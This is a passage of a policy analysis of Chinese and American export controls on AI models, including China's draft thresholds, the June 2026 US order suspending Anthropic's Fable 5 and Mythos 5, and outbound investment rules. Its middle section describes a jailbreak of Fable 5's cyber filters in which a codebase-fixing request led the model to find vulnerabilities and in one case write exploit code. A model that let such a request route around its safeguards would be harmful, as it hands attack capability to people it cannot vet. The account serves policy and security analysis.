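ChinaTalk, relying on Epoch AI's estimates, found that no Chinese model released by 20 October had met the compute test of 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four models had passed 2 trillion parameters: Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8.

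The two tests give such different results because many Chinese developers build "mixture of experts" models, which use only a small part of their network for each token. One of the Qwen models has the full name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. By the usual convention, that means 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active for any one token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the number of tokens that would bring this model to the threshold is:

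10^26 ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

Alibaba trained its 2025 Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If all 2.4 trillion parameters of a model were active for every token, training on 7 trillion tokens would be enough to reach the compute threshold. A compute test alone would therefore miss most of the models that China has reason to protect.

The size test will probably cover more models each year. DeepSeek and Z.ai already have models near or above 1 trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). But ChinaTalk points out that developers could keep their models just under 2 trillion parameters, much as Nvidia kept its chips just under the chip limits.

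The ranking test adjusts automatically as the field advances, but its results are very hard to predict. The draft counts rankings on overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety, training efficiency and other measures, and it names no ranking body. ChinaTalk notes that existing rankings often disagree. A small model that came ninth on a safety ranking might need a licence, even though a government worried about misuse should have little reason to restrict it. A model could also drop out of the top ten because rivals had improved, and it would then need no export licence under this test, even though it was as capable as before.

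### Models trained on sensitive data

Two more entries depend on the model's training data. Exporting a large model offered as a service would be banned if it was trained on China's "core data" and would need a licence if it was trained on "important data". China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Core data is a narrower and more sensitive category.

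Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the example of a company that trains a model on important data in China and sends only the weights to a foreign customer. The company would have to check these entries even though the data never leaves the country, because the draft treats the model as a separate export from the data.

A model trained on important data would not need a licence if the data was lawfully public. It would also not need one if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the training data, the data had not substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technologies in its field, the developer had taken security measures, and the model's output did not reproduce the data. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 36 trillion tokens could include up to 36 billion tokens of important data.

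These exceptions don't apply to the three tests above. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, combines the two entries, as if a model needed both important data and 2 trillion parameters to be restricted. Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal list them separately, so on their reading a 2.4 trillion parameter model trained only on public web pages is still restricted.

### Open release and interim registration

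China's public-domain exclusion resembles the American one. The draft doesn't cover technology that a developer has already released as open source or described in a published paper. But the two governments treat a new model's first release differently. Under entry 4E091, an American developer could publish weights of any size without seeking approval. In China, the developer would need a licence to release a model above the thresholds, although MOFCOM says it would grant this automatically. In answers to reporters reproduced by IThome, the ministry describes the process as essentially "file and export".

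| | Entry 4E091 | Announcement 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Other ways to qualify | None | 2 trillion parameters, or a global top-ten ranking |
| Technology besides weights | No | Checkpoints, source code, design, training and inference methods |
| Models already public | Exempt | Exempt |
| First release of open weights | No licence | Automatic licence |
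| Models made abroad | Yes, if the developer used US-controlled hardware | Only where technology moves out of China |
| Status in early December 2026 | Removed, never enforced | Draft, with interim registration |

Automatic licensing places little burden on developers, but it gives MOFCOM advance notice of each release, and the ministry could later stop granting licences automatically. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, makes the same point about the whole draft, arguing that Beijing is showing it can cut off its open models, though it isn't doing so now. ChinaTalk notes that the draft excludes weights that are already public, which gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

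The only part already in force requires companies to register with MOFCOM before they export any of the 40 technologies. It took effect on 16 October and also covers exports that were already under way. Companies must register when they transfer ownership to someone abroad, license the technology for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it, and MOFCOM can add further cases. Exporters must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

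ChinaTalk found no precedent for registration during the comment period in any earlier revision of the catalogue. It suggests the ministry wants better data before deciding what to license. The form also asks about exports made without a contract, which could mean open releases or code that a parent shares with a subsidiary. Tarn's parent would probably be wise to register before sending Tarn a covered model.

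Comments closed on 15 November. Two days later Jincheng Tongda & Neal still described the licence requirements and bans as proposals, and MOFCOM had announced no final catalogue by early December. Exporters therefore have to keep registering, with no date for the end of that duty or the start of the licence requirements.

### How well 10^26 identifies the leading models

Anthropic has published the best evidence on this. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance benchmarks, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The statement comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) also quotes the statement as saying that many of the models used "considerably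 less", and adds that the figures include the reinforcement learning that follows the first stage of training.

So if BIS had kept and enforced entry 4E091, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a licence under that entry. But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more training compute than the threshold without contradicting the statement. If they did, the entry would still have covered the models that worried the Commerce Department in June.

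Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, but after Kaplan's statement he concluded that the real number was well below that. If informed outsiders can be wrong by a factor of three or more, officials would have to rely on developers' own records to apply a compute threshold.

Efficiency gains erode a fixed threshold even when everyone reports honestly. Nesov guesses that new training methods in 2026 gave about three times as much capability per operation as the methods before them. Suppose an imaginary developer gets that gain between one year's model and the next:

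| Model | Operations | Efficiency | Equivalent under the old methods | Needs a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 × 10^26 | 1 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Second year, equally capable | 0.67 × 10^26 | 3 | 2 × 10^26 | No |
| Second year, more capable | 0.9 × 10^26 | 3 | 2.7 × 10^26 | No |

The last model is as good as one that would have taken 35 percent more compute than the first, yet it falls below the threshold. A government could keep up by dividing the threshold by three after each threefold efficiency gain. After two such gains, the threshold would be about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, low enough to cover GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took about 2 × 10^25 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. A lower threshold covers old models along with new ones because the number of operations doesn't reflect how well the developer used them.

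An alternative is to measure the result of training. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers pace their work by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. This measure captures gains from more efficient pretraining but misses gains from later training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

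Kaplan prefers to combine several tests, including what the finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring. He was writing about the pace of development, but an export rule could use similar tests. Officials would then have to examine each model, which takes longer than checking a reported number, and developers would find it harder to predict which models needed a licence.

### The argument that weight controls prevent harm

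Controls on weights prevent harm only if all of these claims are true:

1. Officials can tell which models are dangerous before the weights leave the developer.
2. The developer still has sole control of the weights when the rule applies.
3. Someone who can't get the weights also can't get a similar model elsewhere.
4. The law lets the government require a licence.
5. The harm avoided is worth more than what the control costs.

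Compute is a weak guide to how dangerous a model is, for the reasons above, and direct testing is still unreliable. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that officials will sometimes misjudge a model, and that an open model on the wrong side of a "badly drawn line" spreads worldwide. Officials who wrongly hold back a release can allow it a month later, but nobody can recall weights once they are out.

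This asymmetry is a reason to test models before release, which people with quite different interests support. Amodei wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026), Cheung and Wang saw Chinese officials moving towards free release of basic models, security review for frontier models and domestic use only for the most sensitive. Announcement 48 also has tiers, but its tests are based more on size and rank than on danger.

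A developer loses sole control of a model's weights once it publishes them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts this and argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Two candidates are the period before release and hardware, since people need chips to run a model as well as to train it. The weights of the 2.4 trillion parameter Qwen model would fill the memory of 30 H100s at one byte per parameter, or 15 if rounded to half a byte.

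A shortage of chips would therefore limit a company that wanted to serve such a model to millions of people. It would hardly affect a small group planning one cyberattack, since two ordinary servers hold 16 H100s. Chinese developers such as Z.ai sell through Amazon's cloud, and cloud companies could refuse to host a dangerous model, but anyone with servers could still run a downloaded copy. So hardware controls are better at slowing a rival state or company than at stopping a terrorist.

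Whether a refused buyer can find a substitute depends largely on what Chinese developers publish. Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June. Lawfare describes the release as a response to the order, but Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order probably affected only the timing and marketing. The release also doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was as good as Anthropic's models. Kimi K3 is better evidence that buyers had a substitute, because five weeks after the order, and within a day of its release, it overtook Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for frontend coding. That is only one ranking for one kind of work, but someone who wanted Fable 5 for frontend coding had a free alternative.

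An American control on weights would become more effective if China stopped publishing its best models, because a refused buyer would have fewer alternatives. Users would still keep the versions they had already downloaded and lose only later ones. Reuters reported in July that MOFCOM had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a bar on public release. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS, in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, reads the October draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights.

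Beijing has good reasons not to go that far. Cheung and Wang argue that open weights help make up for China's shortage of compute and give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. Open weights also let China take advantage of the fact that the US has no legal tool for regulating published weights. For now, automatic licensing does not change the supply of substitutes.

### Are weights speech?

The US government's legal power to control model weights is uncertain. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway.

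The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the government required licences to export encryption source code, including code that academics wanted to post online. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeal judges held that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on publication. The full court withdrew that decision so that it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could rule. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

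Weights fit this reasoning less well. People write and read source code, but nobody writes weights one by one or can read an idea from a list of 2 trillion numbers, so a court could treat weights as part of a machine. However, researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on their work, and a court might see little difference between that and posting code.

If courts did protect weights as speech, the government could perhaps still require a license to publish them, but licensing would have to be quick and subject to court review. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to act within a short deadline and bear the burden of proof, with prompt review by a court. Export license applications, by contrast, can take months, applicants often have to overcome a presumption of denial, and Congress exempted export control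 decisions from most ordinary court review.

The free-speech argument is much weaker when a company wants to sell secret weights to one foreign buyer, because the company isn't addressing the public. Entry 4E091 applied only to unpublished weights, so it mostly avoided this objection. The objection would apply directly to a rule that stopped developers from publishing weights. MOFCOM doesn't face a comparable legal obstacle to requiring a licence for open releases.

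### What a control on open weights would cost

A Brookings publication argues that controls would do too much harm, calling new policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead in AI. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, supporters of open release also argue that it speeds up development and lets many people look for security flaws.

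Amodei agrees that open weights help competition and give customers more control, but he doubts that wide access to capable models necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gives the example of biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deploy. This disagreement matters more than the choice of threshold, because even a perfectly effective control on publication makes people less safe if defenders gain more from open models, while a single release could do more harm than years of lost competition if attackers gain more.

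Amodei does oppose one kind of restriction, a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, which some officials were reportedly considering in July. He argues that most of those likely to misuse a model are not legitimate American businesses, and that the ban would leave the models available to everyone else. He concedes that it would protect American AI companies, including his own, from competition. He also argues that open release matters little to the threat from a hostile state, because the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to an army.

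## Is using a model an export? The June 2026 order to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national use two of its models. Ordinary users never receive a model's weights, so the order treated using a model over a network as an export. No American export control was known to have done this before. The department withdrew the order after 18 days.

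### The order, from 12 June to 1 July

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was released to the public and has filters that block most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer filters and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work.

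Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, found a way around Fable 5's filters (a "jailbreak"). Amazon's security team reportedly told the White House about it, according to InfoQ (2026).

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, in an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that took effect at once. It required a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff.

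Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The R Street Institute, a think tank, points out that people don't state their nationality when they sign up and can easily fake their location. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. The list had more than 100 companies and institutions, according to Reuters reporting in The State of AI. The department had assessed the risk of diversion, and Lutnick concluded that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had stronger safeguards. That makes more sense if officials cared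 mainly about who the users were, because they could vet 100 organisations but not Fable's millions of customers.

The department lifted both controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Officials gave several reasons. In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed official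 said the model had to stay locked until the government had hardened its national security systems.

These reasons call for different remedies. A better filter would satisfy Sacks, who said he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable to general release. But it would not make government computers any safer from Mythos or stop a foreign intelligence officer from opening an account under a false name. Bove (2026) reports that when the order ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That wording leaves unclear which concern had mattered.

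Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases.

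Anthropic later reported that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that the reported results were not dangerous. They are weaker evidence about the technique itself, which might work on hard flaws as well as easy ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but outsiders can't check this without the Amazon report. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

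The Commerce Department published neither the letter nor its evidence, and the press obtained the letter from other sources. In a letter on 18 June, four House members from both parties asked for the technical evaluations. They also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

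Some people suspected the order was politically motivated. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly planned no such controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. But the warning came from one of Anthropic's large investors, so officials probably didn't invent the concern, though they may have acted faster because they disliked the company.

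### Is a model "technology"?

The order was lawful only if each of these claims is true:

1. The model is technology, or some other item, under BIS's jurisdiction.
2. Anthropic exports or releases that item when it answers a foreign user's prompt.
3. The provisions Lutnick cited allow a licence requirement for the whole world.

The export control statute defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use an item. The regulations use the word "required", according to Mayer Brown's analysis in Mondaq (2026). Under either wording, the information must help someone make or use a separate item, and Lutnick didn't name one.

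Rozenshtein thinks weights fit the definition best. The AI Diffusion Rule's entry for weights did not help the department, because the government had promised not to enforce that rule and the weights stayed on the servers anyway. Lutnick named the models themselves. Mayer Brown believes this was the first time the department had treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

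Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could count as exports instead. If Fable wrote working code for breaking into a power company's network, that answer might be information necessary for using controlled hacking software, and the user would clearly have received it. This theory covers only dangerous answers. It might justify blocking them for foreign users, but a ban on every foreign user would also stop a Canadian from getting help with a wedding speech. To justify the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the two kinds of request, which is the same factual dispute as before.

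Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic could plausibly rely on the exemption for widely disseminated software. This argument seems weak because many people could use Fable, but none could obtain the model or pass it on, as they could with published software.

### Does answering a prompt release the model?

Sharing technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it is "released" to them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that "reveals" the technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, nor is potential access to technology. A Fable user sees the model's answers but can't read its weights, design or source code in them. If the user is abroad, an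 export requires sending something out of the country, and Anthropic sends text.

BIS had considered similar services three times. In the first opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) advised that renting out computing power is not an export and that providers had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. It added that a provider still needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

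In its 2011 opinion, BIS said that a cloud company made no deemed export if its foreign network administrators saw customers' controlled data, because the company was not the exporter of that data (Export Law Blog, *Once More Unto the Breach*, 2011). This reasoning helps Anthropic less, since Anthropic owns the model that its foreign employees work on.

The closest precedent is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014). A company asked about customers who use an application on its servers without downloading it, and BIS answered that this involves no export of software. Fable's users do much the same thing. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", so the government could argue that using Fable involves an export of technology. It would have to identify technology that reaches the user, and the best candidates are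 again particular answers from the model.

None of these opinions mentions AI models, and Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the first two covered only a limited range of situations. But companies relied on all three, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. The pending Remote Access Security Act, and BIS's later decision to regulate rentals through rules on the chips, also suggest that BIS had no direct power over remote use.

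The government's best reply is probably that users could distill Fable, or train a rival model on its answers, so letting them ask questions might amount to handing over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, the compiled form of a program. An expert can sometimes do that with great effort, yet the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the argument supports limits on bulk use better than a ban on all use.

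### Does a military-intelligence rule justify a worldwide ban?

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the regulations, which he applied to every foreign person. The section lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

Restricting users outside the listed countries has some justification, because a Chinese officer could use an account registered in Portugal. A ban on Chinese accounts alone would stop only people who didn't disguise their location. But the officer could pose as an American just as easily, and the order left Americans free to use the models. Section 744.22 also applies only to items and movements that export law already covers, so it can't make answering a prompt an export if it isn't one already.

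The other provision Lutnick cited allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a worldwide order better because it isn't tied to military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the statute requires for identifying such technologies.

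*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes the case for the government. It argues that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that if a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This is a good reason to act quickly only if the department has jurisdiction.

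The Treasury's sanctions powers might have suited the purpose better in one respect, because its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the sanctions statute exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

So the department probably exceeded its powers when it restricted ordinary users. It had a much stronger case for restricting foreign employees at Anthropic who could open the weights, because that access probably is a release. Rozenshtein points out that those employees included some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

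### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion is an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, and it had built its platform on Fable 5.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion relies on a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order exceeded the export control statute. Legion also argues that Fable and its answers are protected informational materials. Since Congress has shielded export control decisions from most ordinary court review, Legion's best chance is probably its claim that the department had no power to issue the order.

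The department lifted the order a week after Legion sued, and no ruling appears to have followed. The government can argue that nothing remains for a judge to decide. Legion can answer that Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again.

### The order applied to particular users

The table compares the wording of the June letter with BIS's older view that remote use exports nothing.

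| Case | Under the June letter | Under the older view |
|---|---|---|
| An Indian engineer on a work visa in California asks Fable to debug code | Licence needed, as a deemed export to India | No licence |
| An Indian engineer with permanent US residency asks the same question | No licence | No licence |
| An American asks it while visiting Paris | Licence needed, because of the destination | No licence |
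| A Danish company's accounting software sends customers' questions to Fable | Licence needed | No licence |
| An American in Ohio emails Fable's answer to a client in Beijing | No licence for Anthropic | No licence for Anthropic |

Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by foreign nationals, but Lutnick's wording covered exports to any destination as well as to any foreign person. An American in Paris could therefore lose access too.

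The R Street Institute notes that the order did not stop Americans from forwarding answers to foreigners, as in the Ohio case. If an answer contained controlled technology, the person in Ohio would be the exporter and might need a licence. Anthropic would usually not know about the email.

If Fable's answers count as exported technology, the Danish company might also need permission to pass them on to a customer in another country. Even an American company could have trouble if its product calls Fable automatically and foreign staff see the results. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every internal tool and customer workflow that called the two models, and to consider disabling or rerouting them.

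Suppose Tarn collected millions of Fable's answers before 12 June and trained its coding assistant on them. The order could stop Tarn from collecting more, but did not cover the assistant. BIS could try to claim jurisdiction over the assistant as a foreign product made directly from American technology. It would first have to show that the answers were technology covered by the foreign direct product rule. A broad version of that claim would be hard to limit, because so much web text now comes from American models that most new foreign models have probably trained on some of it.

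### Staged releases and government previews

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners on 26 June, the same day that Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request and called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability. No export order against OpenAI is known, but it had just seen its competitor Anthropic receive one.

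Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It also agreed to report significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside staff and compute for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of a jailbreak, based on:

- how much capability the attacker gains over existing tools;
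- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone can find it.

Based on Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on at least the first of these. A shared scale would have made the June dispute between officials and the company more concrete, though they could still have disagreed about the scores.

These arrangements are formally voluntary. An executive order of 2 June set up early government access of up to 30 days and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. But Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the Anthropic order makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice,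 hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane also notes that the exact terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. It wants Congress to establish a transparent process for doing so, based on technical facts.

### How customers responded

Many of the first complaints came from people who defend computer systems. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from defenders. Their argument was reasonable, because attackers could keep using their other tools.

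Lawyers began advising customers to change their contracts. Many contracts give customers credits for a few hours of downtime and a right to leave after a long failure, but an 18-day shutdown ordered by the government falls between the two. The law firm Spencer Fane recommends separate terms for such a shutdown, with lower fees, help in moving to another model, and eventually a right to terminate. It also suggests that AI suppliers promise to tell customers about any pending is-informed letter. This advice doesn't show how many companies have obtained such terms.

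Outside the United States, the shutdown strengthened an existing argument for domestic AI. Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) made that argument for India in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, noting that businesses worldwide had built their work on a model that disappeared overnight. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode to other G7 leaders as a warning about relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI. These statements of intent don't establish that foreign customers left in large numbers.

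A supplier in another country doesn't fully solve the problem, because that country's government might also cut off access. A customer is safer running downloaded weights on its own servers, since they keep working whatever the developer's government decides. But the customer then has to pay for the chips and accept a model that may be weaker than the best one available over a network.

### Why the Chinese draft leaves access free

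China's draft catalogue of October 2026 covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not providing access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. Tarn's parent could therefore run a 2.4-trillion-parameter model in Shenzhen and sell answers to a customer in Paris without a licence. It would need a licence to copy the weights to Tarn's servers in Singapore to give customers faster service.

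This is close to BIS's 2014 position, since both depend on whether the software itself moves. It also suits China's commercial interests, because Chinese developers can earn money abroad while the weights stay in China. But the exemption doesn't guarantee foreign customers continued service, since MOFCOM was reportedly discussing limits on foreign access only three months earlier.

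## Restrictions on investment and takeovers

A foreign company that can't get a licence for a developer's technology could try to buy the developer. It would then control the source code and customer data and employ the engineers, even if nobody sends a file abroad. In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, for about $2 billion. Four months later, China's government ordered the companies to reverse the deal. The US government had already asked questions about a much smaller American investment in Manus.

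Small investments raise a different concern because American investments often come with "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). An established fund can help a start-up recruit, introduce it to customers and persuade other investors to take it seriously. The case for restricting investment depends heavily on these benefits, because Chinese investors already have plenty of money.

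### The American outbound rule

The current American rule, Part 850 of the Treasury's regulations (U.S. Treasury, 2024), took effect on 2 January 2025. It applies to American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under American law, and anyone in the United States. They must also report certain deals by foreign companies they control and take all reasonable steps to prevent deals that the rule would ban.

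The rule covers investments in Chinese companies (including those in Hong Kong and Macau) that do certain work on chips, quantum technology or AI. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated there or has its headquarters or main place of business there, or if Chinese persons hold at least half of its shares or votes. Tarn counts as Chinese because its parent is in Shenzhen, as it does under the ultimate-parent test for chips. A holding company in the Cayman Islands also counts if it gets most of its revenue from a Chinese AI developer in which it holds shares.

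For AI companies, the outcome depends on what they develop. The last column shows what the Treasury proposed in October 2026.

| What the Chinese company develops | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A system intended for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Ban | Ban |
| A model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Ban | Ban |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^24 operations | Ban | Ban |
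| Any other model trained with more than 10^23 operations | Notice | Ban |
| A system intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or robot control | Notice | Ban |
| Most other AI systems | Neither | Ban |

Under the current rule, a deal that would otherwise need only notice is banned if the company is on the Entity List or one of several other government lists.

The notice threshold of 10^23 operations is low. The 757 H100s allowed under the rental limit, running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed, could reach it in about four days and would need almost 13 months to reach 10^25.

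The threshold for a ban is a tenth of the one in the deleted export control on model weights, so it covers models that the export control would have missed. The largest of the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released in April 2025 had 22 billion active parameters and trained on about 36 trillion tokens:

6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 operations

That is just under half the threshold for a ban. A model with 95 billion active parameters, like the larger Qwen model described earlier, trained on the same number of tokens would use about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the ban would apply.

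Americans can still buy Alibaba shares on the stock exchange, however. The main exceptions cover:

- publicly traded securities, and shares in registered funds such as index funds;
- passive investments of up to $2 million in a private fund, or larger ones if the fund promises in a binding contract not to use the money for covered deals;
- the purchase of all Chinese-held shares in a company, if the rule no longer covers the company afterwards;
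- deals that an investor had made a binding commitment to fund before the rule took effect.

An investor loses the exceptions for public securities and passive fund investments if it gets rights in the Chinese company beyond the standard minority protections. This fits the theory of intangible benefits, because someone who buys a few shares on an exchange does little to help the company hire engineers.

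An investor has to investigate the company and decide for itself which category the deal falls into. Unlike an exporter, it doesn't normally apply for permission. If the deal requires only notice, the investor has 30 days after completion to file the notice. If the investor didn't make a reasonable inquiry, the Treasury can treat it as having known what that inquiry would have revealed. The Treasury can also order the investor to sell a banned investment.

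The Treasury announced its first penalty in October 2026. It fined Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, $200,000 for not reporting that its Chinese fund had invested $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai developer of AI for robots. National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program* notes that the investment itself appears to have been legal. The maximum civil penalty is the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the deal. The fine exceeded twice the deal's value, $184,956, so the Treasury must have relied on the fixed amount. Legal 500's *Treasury's First Outbound Investment Penalty* (2026) points out that the current rule sets no general minimum investment size for the notice requirement.

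### The COINS Act and the proposed ban

The programme originally rested on an executive order, which a president could have revoked without Congress. In December 2025 Congress gave it a statutory basis through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the defence authorisation act for 2026. The Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the covered sectors. It also extends the programme to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under the Maduro government, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'*.

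The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the existing ones stay in force until then, as Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* explains. The Treasury released its proposal on 22 October 2026 and is accepting comments until 7 December.

The proposal would replace the AI categories with a single ban on covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system. It would also add biotechnology, which the COINS Act doesn't name, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026). Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's explanation that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models, described earlier, supports that judgment.

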